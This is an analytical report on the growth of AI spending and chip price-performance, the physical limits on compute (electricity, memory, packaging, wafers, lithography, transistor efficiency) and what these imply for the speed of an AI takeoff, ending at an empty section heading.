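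Critics also point to circular financing, in which a supplier lends its money or credit to its own customers. Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion debt for Anthropic's TPU systems. Google, which is also an investor in Anthropic, backs the rent on the data centers. The lenders are mostly outsiders with money at risk, so the demand isn't fictitious. Some of them lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. But that unguaranteed portion is only 13% of the total, so the deal mainly shows that investors trust Broadcom. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a customer and owe up to $29 billion at the same time.

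A few buyers account for much of the demand. OpenAI and Anthropic make up more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders on the big cloud companies' books, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Their orders are about ten times the two companies' yearly revenue. Oracle is the most exposed of the five by cash flow. Its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), *AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*.

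Investors have started to object to AI spending. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day in October after it reported strong earnings but negative free cash flow. A week later, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value in one day, partly because of that spending, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, though (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

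Spending will probably grow fast for another year or so, but there is much less evidence about what follows. Contracts already cover much of the spending for 2027. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, though some of that is for energy and runs for years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six of the largest builders (the five and SpaceX) will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover only in 2029. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue growth speeds up and capex growth slows in 2028. Growth of 1.8× a year would take capex past 5% of GDP in 2028, so a forecast that extends the recent rate beyond 2027 needs revenue to grow faster than S&P expects.

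### Government money

Governments could keep AI spending growing after companies stop increasing theirs, because governments can fund projects that earn no profit, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. So far American support has been indirect, such as subsidies for chip factories and faster tax deductions for equipment under a law of July 2025. The tax change saves companies only about $6 per $100 of equipment, assuming a 21% tax rate, a 10% discount rate, and a deduction taken at once instead of in six yearly parts.

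Direct government spending would have to be enormous to sustain capex growth for long. A program as large as Apollo at its peak, 0.4% of GDP, would add $126 billion to the $755 billion that the five companies plan for 2026. At 1.8× a year, capex grows by that much in about three months. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, and spending the same amount on AI as well would equal about 17 months of growth.

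Public money would matter more if private investment collapsed. The government could buy idle data centers cheaply or guarantee their owners' debts, and a program the size of Apollo would be large compared with what companies were still spending.

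## Power, memory, factories and the physics of chips

Factory output and electricity supply limit how many AI chips buyers can get and run, however much they spend. These limits on volume slow the growth of what money can buy, while limits on how good each chip can get slow price-performance. In 2026 the limits on volume mattered much more, because the makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI chip, had sold nearly everything they could produce, and the best chips still used hundreds of times more energy per operation than the estimated minimum for present transistor technology.

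### The forecast of August 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run the world could physically support by 2030. For each limit, Epoch AI projected the total supply, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and converted that amount to FLOP.

| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
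| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time for data to pass through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest run has grown 4× a year since Grok 4, which public data cannot confirm, and continues to, it will reach that level around the end of 2029.

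### Electricity

In November 2026 the AI data center with the most power was one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 was second, with 946 MW. Epoch AI often infers these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

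*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which used data up to early 2025, projected slower growth. If past trends continued, the leading system would need 600 MW in June 2026, 1 GW in June 2027 and 9 GW in June 2030, when it would have 2 million chips costing $200 billion. The leading system passed 1 GW about seven months earlier than projected. The study considered the money attainable, and also the chips, since 2 million would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production. It expected power to be the main obstacle, because 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and far more than any existing industrial site uses.

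Growth at single sites will probably slow for a while. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and a return to the earlier trend around the start of 2028. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, so a site that opens in late 2028 may not have broken ground yet and may be missing from the list.

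Such construction times are surprising given the lead times Epoch AI listed in 2024. In the United States, a new transmission line took about ten years, connecting a new power plant to the grid took five, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. Developers avoided some of these queues by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. They can afford to, because a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, while the H100s that a kilowatt supports cost about $17,000. At the usual depreciation of 28% a year, those chips would lose about $4,800 in value if they sat idle for a year, which is more than the plant costs per kilowatt.

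Meeting the total demand for power is harder than supplying any one site. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, when they held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 22 GW. The stock of compute has been growing 3.3× a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt improves 1.34× a year, so the stock's power needs grow about 2.5× a year. At that rate, the stock would need roughly 330 GW at the end of 2028, about two thirds of the average output of all American power plants in 2023.

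Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of power use was too low. It expected AI data centers in the United States to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so AI chips there needed about 16 GW at the end of 2025. At recent growth, that figure will pass 30 GW in late 2026 or in 2027. Epoch AI had relied on projections by utilities and independent analysts, and had called its assumption conservative.

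Power was probably not the tightest limit in 2026. If it had been, chips would have piled up waiting for buildings. But CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut the time between delivery and use from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of that year. This is weak evidence, since a company that orders chips only after securing power would show the same pattern.

### Packaging and memory

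A limit on chip supply slows growth only if buyers want more chips than they can get. To test this, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It calculated how long the chips need to do the arithmetic and to move data to and from memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 benchmark runs. The chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for long coding sessions.

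Demand could have been between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. That estimate assumes every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Capacity was growing 3.4× a year and demand roughly 10×. The demand figures are rough because they mix small and large models, but demand was growing so much faster than capacity that buyers would probably have taken more chips in 2026.

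Making an AI chip takes three scarce inputs: silicon wafers printed with arithmetic circuits, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does nearly all the printing and packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC expanded the capacity of CoWoS, its packaging process, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports an estimate of 130,000 by the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Capacity has grown about 2.1× a year since 2023, slightly faster than the 30% to 100% a year that Epoch AI expected in 2024. Under the plan, growth would slow to about 1.4×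 a year after 2026.

Packaging can expand this fast because the equipment arrives in seven to nine months or a little longer, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Packaging capacity was still short in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Wei was responding to competition from Intel's packaging, so he had a reason to stress demand for TSMC's. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites TrendForce's projection that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

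Memory became the tighter input during 2025. In the second half of that year, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the three makers produced. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines, which suggests they can't get enough HBM elsewhere.

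Micron's estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, suggest that supply is growing about 1.9× a year, though higher prices may account for some of that growth. Each chip also needs more HBM, with Nvidia's B300 carrying twice as much as the H200. If HBM output doubled and every chip needed twice as much, the number of chips would not grow. Memory makers can add some output by converting lines that make ordinary memory. New factories usually take two to three years, so most of the added output before 2028 has to come from plants already under construction.

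### Wafers and lithography machines

In 2024 Epoch AI thought wafers were unlikely to be the main limit on chip production. This looked right in 2025, when the four big designers used only about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge wafers made worldwide. Phones, PCs and other products took most of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

By 2026 that margin was shrinking. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported a shortage of wafers for TSMC's 3 nm process, which Nvidia's Rubin uses. In June, Wei told reporters that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Supplies were still short late in the third quarter, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

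Wafer output grows slowly because a new factory takes several years to build. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that output of leading-edge wafers would grow 5% to 20% a year. If AI's use of these wafers doubles every year, as packaging capacity has, and total output grows 20% a year, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 33% in 2027, 56% in 2028 and 93% in 2029. AI chip companies could therefore sustain this pace for only a few more years by outbidding phone makers.

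New factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Patel estimates that it takes 3.5 machines to make 1 GW of AI chips a year. The roughly 700 machines that would exist by 2030 could make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

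The power that new chips need determines when this limit would bind. Buyers took about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which at 1.1 kilowatts each is about 18 GW a year. New compute has been growing 2.5× a year and computing per watt 1.34×, so the power needed for new chips grows about 1.9× a year. It would reach 100 GW, half the output of all the machines, in autumn 2028, and 200 GW in autumn 2029. The notes also expect the machines to become the bottleneck between 2028 and 2030. Both estimates depend on the same analyst's figure for machines per gigawatt, so they are not independent.

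### How long a run can last

The largest training runs have also grown by lasting longer, with their duration increasing about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI expects them to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach the economic limit of about nine months.

Algorithms improve about 3× a year and hardware price-performance about 1.35×, so a dollar of chip time becomes about 4.05 times as useful each year. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a deadline D years away, has a fixed budget per month, and waits w years before starting. The useful compute is proportional to:

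> 4.05^w × (D − w)

Waiting makes each month of the run more productive but leaves fewer months. The product is largest when the time left for the run is:

> D − w = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years ≈ 8.6 months

With a deadline 18 months away, a developer who starts at once gets 18 months of work at today's efficiency. One who waits until 8.6 months remain works three times as efficiently and gets the equivalent of 26 months. One who waits until only three months remain gets about 17. Starting 8.6 months before the deadline is best for any deadline at least that far away.

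The best length for a training run changes if algorithms improve faster or slower than 3× a year, and Epoch AI's interval for it is 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, the largest runs reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, a training compute record that had been growing 5× a year would grow about 3.6× a year, unless developers added chips faster.

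The limit is soft. Developers can add newly bought chips during a run, which removes part of the reason to wait for hardware. If the formula includes only algorithmic progress, the best run length is about 11 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the trend could continue until 2031 if developers accepted three-year runs. But by the end of such a run, the methods chosen at its start would be 27 times less efficient than the newest ones, so a competitor could match the result with a much smaller run.

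### Energy per operation

As chips become harder to improve, each further gain in compute takes more power plants and more wafers. A GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and draws about 1,400 watts:

> 1,400 ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the minimum energy per operation for CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit that nearly all chips use. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. Their central estimate is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per four-bit operation, or 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

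Physics sets a much lower minimum for the heat a device must release when it erases one bit. This minimum, the Landauer limit, equals Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2.

| | Joules | GB300's energy per operation as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 4-bit operation on a GB300 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 |
| One 4-bit operation at the estimated limit of present transistors | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 440 |
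| Erasing one bit at room temperature (Landauer limit) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 33 million |

Ho and colleagues estimate the headroom at about 200-fold over 2023 processors, so it should have shrunk since then. But Nvidia's 2023 chips had no 4-bit floating-point mode, so the estimate must depend on a conversion from longer formats. The real headroom may be anywhere from 200-fold to 440-fold.

The 33 million figure overstates what engineers could gain even in theory. One operation erases many bits, and a switch that used only the Landauer energy would be wrong about half the time because of thermal noise. A chip that makes 10²⁰ switches a second needs about 80 times the Landauer energy for each switch to limit such errors to one a day.

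Epoch AI gives two different rates for progress in energy efficiency, about 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. At those rates, chips would use up a 200-fold to 440-fold headroom sometime between about 2041 and 2049. Progress will probably slow long before that. TSMC advertises that its 2 nm process uses 25% to 30% less power than its 3 nm process at the same speed. One such step every two and a half years would improve efficiency by 12% to 15% a year. The rest of the recent gains came mostly from matrix units and shorter number formats, which are largely one-time improvements.

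The IRDS roadmap also points to smaller gains. Its recent editions keep gate length at about 12 nm from around 2028, whereas its predecessor projected gates shorter than 10 nm by 2021. The roadmap projects that supply voltage will fall only from 0.7 V to about 0.6 V in the 2030s, which would save about a quarter of the switching energy. It projects that further growth in density will come from stacking layers of transistors.

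### Stacking, optical links and new designs

Stacking fits more transistors into the same area, but each layer adds heat that has to escape through the same surface. Stacking therefore raises a chip's speed more than its efficiency, and each layer adds to the manufacturing cost.

Stacking memory on top of the arithmetic circuits would save energy, because moving data takes more energy than computing with it. Reading one bit from HBM takes roughly 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 4-bit number takes about 170 times as much energy as one operation. A GB300 can read 8 trillion bytes a second, which uses around 250 watts, or 18% of its power. Even if stacking eliminated this power use, the chip would do only about 1.2 times as much computing per watt, and the larger benefit would be faster inference.

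Optical links carry data between chips as light instead of electrical signals. Nvidia said in 2025 that its new optical switches were 3.5 times as power-efficient as older equipment. If links use a tenth of a data center's power, that improvement would save 7% of the total. Better links could help more by raising utilization, and they would make it easier to spread one training run over several sites with separate power supplies. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that neither distance nor bandwidth would prevent this.

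Less conventional designs could bring larger gains, but these are much less certain. Analog chips multiply numbers inside the memory cells that store them, which avoids moving the data, but they lose precision and use energy to convert signals between analog and digital. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so the Landauer limit does not apply to it, but it is still at the prototype stage, and neither approach is used to train large models.

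### Which limits come first

| Limit | When it binds | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory | Since 2025 | Probably through 2027 |
| Leading-edge wafers | Since 2026 | Tightest between 2027 and 2029 |
| Run length | 2027 | August 2025 to September 2029 |
| Electricity | About 2028 | Earlier in some regions, later if chips stay scarce |
| Lithography machines | 2028 or 2029 | Depends on one analyst's estimate |
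| Smaller gains from each chip generation | Late 2020s | Gradual, with no clear date |
| Energy limit of present transistors | 2040s | Later if progress slows |
| Landauer limit | Beyond any current forecast | Irrelevant to reversible computing |

Packaging would have been first on this list two years ago. It is missing now because TSMC can expand it faster than the other inputs can grow, though a gap of about 10% remains. Suppliers invest most in whatever is scarcest, so the order of the limits due before 2030 could easily change again, as it did when memory overtook packaging within a few months in 2025. It is much more certain that the energy limit of transistors will come more than a decade after the supply limits.

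Only the scarcest input limits output at any time, so a shortage of one can hide how close the others are to limiting it. While a memory shortage holds back chip production, data centers need less power, which hides how scarce electricity would otherwise be. Slower spending could hide later limits in the same way, and if rapid investment growth ends in 2028, the supply of lithography machines may never become a constraint.

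## What the two growth rates imply for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability, or from having a major economic effect, to far beyond that point. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead measured takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

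Spending and price-performance both affect takeoff speed through *effective compute*, the compute of a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The faster effective compute grows, the less time passes between one level of ability and the next. Spending has supplied most of the growth in compute and is also the part most likely to slow down.

### Spending and the hardware overhang

Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. He expected investors to then pay for larger runs and more chips. By the time the extremely capable system is possible, developers will have used up most of the spare capacity, so nobody can suddenly train a model thousands of times larger than the last one. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's essay in 2021, Yudkowsky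 did not accept that weaker systems would transform the economy first.

The opposite worry is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers work out the software. Many such systems could then be running soon after the first is built. Other people use "overhang" to mean that the largest training run could be made much bigger at short notice. A reader of *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post about the confusion, suggested making that the standard meaning.

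The spending boom has shrunk the overhang in training. By Carey's figures, a company in 2018 could have spent $20 billion on one run, 2,000 times what AlphaGo Zero cost. The same sum is only about 40 times the cost of Grok 4. Counting chips gives a similar ratio. If OpenAI had put all of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 into one nine-month run, at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the run would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 32 times as much as Grok 4. That is still a large jump, but OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for that run.

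The boom has, however, increased the number of AI systems that could run at once. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips made up about 40% of its AI compute and could produce 500 million tokens a second in long coding sessions. That was enough to run 10 million AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. Most of the chips were busy, but their owners could switch them to a more valuable use within days. A new algorithm that turned these agents into good researchers would therefore have a much larger effect in 2026 than in 2020.

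So Christiano's argument is good for training runs but weak for what happens after training. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, takeoff could be extremely fast because a vast amount of compute will have accumulated by then.

Investors also spend less than they could because they don't know what the investment will earn. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, implies that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls that result dubious, because a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much and investors could badly overestimate the returns. Spending rises in steps as evidence comes in, and Christiano's argument depends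 on this pattern.

### When compute grows only as fast as chips improve

If spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance. The time that a hundredfold increase takes is:

> years = ln 100 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table compares growth of 4× a year, roughly the recent pace of the largest runs, with the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI measured for price-performance. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving 3× a year.

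| Growth in compute | 100× more compute | 100× more effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4× a year | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.49× a year | 11.5 years | 3.1 years |
| None | never | 4.2 years |

The drop would be gradual, because the stock of chips keeps growing faster than sales for a while after spending levels off. If the stock had been growing 3.3× a year when spending went flat, it would reach 100 times its starting size after 9.7 years, compared with 11.5 years if the drop were sudden.

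Some forecasters infer from this that transformative AI is most likely to arrive before the slowdown. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective compute transformative AI will take and gives each further order of magnitude the same chance of being enough, much as Cotra spread her estimates over many orders of magnitude. At 12× a year (4 × 3), effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. At 4.5× a year (1.49 × 3), it grows by 0.65, so the chance of reaching transformative AI in a given year falls by 40%. Three more years at the fast rate would add about as many orders of magnitude as the following five years at the slower rate.

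Because compute grows faster before the slowdown, each of those years is a more likely arrival date for transformative AI than any later year, but arrival before the slowdown can still be unlikely. If transformative AI needs ten more tenfold increases in compute, three fast years would supply about three of them, and the other seven would take another ten years.

The calculation also assumes that algorithms would keep improving 3× a year with much less growth in compute. This is doubtful because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take up most of their research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about 3× a year, so each doubling of effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency. In the standard economic model of research,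 progress slows when growth in effort slows. If staff and experimental compute both grew only 1.49× a year, algorithmic progress would also gradually slow toward 1.49× a year. Effective compute would then grow 2.2× a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 5.8 years instead of 3.1.

Cunningham and colleagues give another reason. They cite a finding that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, at 2.5× a year compared with 1.5×. Some improvements may thus be useful only with more compute. In the extreme case they describe:

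> capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute) × compute

Once algorithms get ahead of compute in this model, capability equals compute squared, so it again grows 2.2× (1.49²) a year. The extreme case is probably too pessimistic, but both arguments suggest that a spending plateau would also slow algorithmic progress. If effective compute grew 2.2× a year, the forecaster's chance per year would fall by two thirds, which strengthens the inference that the fast years are the most likely. This could change if AI systems did the research, because research effort could then grow without more staff.

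### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson built a model of this feedback in 2023. Its aim, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, was to find out whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or follow years of AI that was nearly as capable. In the model, as in Cotra's, AI improves continuously with more training compute and better algorithms.

The most important parameters are the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do every job and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of jobs. Davidson's best guesses were about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms for every job, and 10,000 times less for 20% of jobs. Other parameters set how fast spending on training grows, how much research it takes to improve chips and algorithms, and how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.

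The model splits research on software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of these tasks. This increases total research effort, which improves algorithms and chips and so raises effective compute further. With Davidson's settings, AI would take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to 100%, and significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

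Effective compute must grow an average of 21.5× a year to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years. At 12× a year, with no feedback, the crossing takes 3.7 years, so reaching Davidson's three-year result requires feedback, a faster rise in spending, or both. If takeoff begins after spending has leveled off and effective compute grows 2.2× a year, the crossing takes 11.5 years without feedback, about three times as long.

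His guesses put the crossing close to the likely end of the boom. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and three years of algorithmic progress make that equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If effective compute grew 12× a year from there, it would reach 10³² FLOP, enough for 20% of jobs, in early 2029 and 10³⁶ FLOP in late 2032. Both parameters are educated guesses that could each be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

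*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model predicted in 2023 that AI would be able to do all jobs in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Feedback through software, chips and money

AI could speed up some growth rates much sooner than others. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates a software feedback loop from wider loops that add chip design and then chip production. Cunningham and colleagues add a revenue loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more compute.

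| Loop | What it would speed up | Main delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithmic efficiency | Experiments and training runs, from hours to about nine months |
| Chip design | Price-performance | A year or more between chip generations |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Two to three years or more for a new factory |
| Revenue | Spending | Finding customers and raising money, then waiting for the chips |

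Cunningham and colleagues point out that the revenue loop already operates for individual companies, as with Anthropic's purchases of compute in 2026. The loop can increase compute only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops through chip technology and production to start more gradually but think they could become very fast. They estimate that each loop could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Very little of that could come from present transistors, which are within about three orders of magnitude of their estimated energy limit. The rest would need much better algorithms, far more energy or a different kind of computer.

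Only the software loop could produce a takeoff within months, because it needs no new factories. It also depends least on the two growth rates, since neither spending nor price-performance would have to rise. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If effective compute grows 12× a year, three years of progress is a 1,700-fold increase.

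### Whether scarce compute stops the software loop

Critics of these forecasts reply that research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. If the amount of compute is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. The severity of this bottleneck depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output.

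The usual formula is:

> speed of progress = [a × computeʳ + (1 − a) × laborʳ]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

Compute, labor and speed all start at 1, and *a* is the weight of compute. If the elasticity is below 1, *r* is negative, and the labor term approaches zero as labor grows. Adding AI researchers alone can then never make progress more than *a*^(1/*r*) times as fast as today.

Epoch AI made this objection using an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responded by calculating the speed limits that different elasticities imply, giving compute and labor equal weight. The last column of the table repeats his calculation with a weight of two thirds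 for compute.

| Elasticity | r | Speed limit, compute weighted ½ | Speed limit, compute weighted ⅔ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 6× | 3× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× | 8× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024× | 58× |

Davidson thinks a limit below 10× is implausible. He argues that a company with unlimited intelligent labor could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of its software, and that a washing machine factory has no equivalent. He also notes that the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold in studies of manufacturing, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. He concludes that r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would slow the explosion only in its later stages.

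Davidson's equal weights matter more than his post suggests. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, an input's weight equals its share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With compute weighted at two thirds, the most pessimistic value of r that Davidson considers likely, −0.2, gives a limit of 8×, which is inside the range he calls implausible. Either compute's true weight is lower, or r is closer to zero, or the limit really is that low.

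A low limit on the speedup would still allow very fast progress for a while. If algorithms improve 3× a year now, a sixfold speedup would mean 3⁶, or 729×, a year. But ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow over time once the speedup reached its limit.

Davidson's best reply is that the number of experiments is not fixed, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest runs. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen for ten years, since the largest runs grew faster than the stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a hard bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because developers also hired very quickly in those years.

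Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If developers responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. On this test the elasticity was 2.58, high enough that scarce compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

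A second version of the test used the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs instead of raw compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra large experiments.

The second result is less informative than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate rests on the same assumption. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

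The AI Futures model accounts for limits on compute for experiments from the start. Its forecasters expect AI to automate coding first, which helps less and less as a project runs short of compute. After that, the speed of takeoff depends on research taste, or how well the AI chooses and interprets experiments. In the median simulation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste is improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

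Small differences in that ratio have large effects. Ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first if each takes 20% longer than the last, but only 3.2 times as long if each takes 70% as long as the last. The forecasters assumed the faster case in their earlier model, but only 17% of the new simulations are at least that fast.

The final forecasts are faster than the simulations, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the economy. Mainly for this reason, the forecaster Eli Lifland raised the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%. He raised the chance of doing it in under one year only from 26% to 30%, which fits the long delays in the hardware loops.

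Whether compute is still growing quickly when AI takes over research depends on when that happens. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, about when spending growth may start to falter. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts nearly complete automation of AI research around 2032. In that case, developers might have to rely much more on software. METR also found that one uncertain parameter in the AI Futures model could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

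### The newer estimates of 2026

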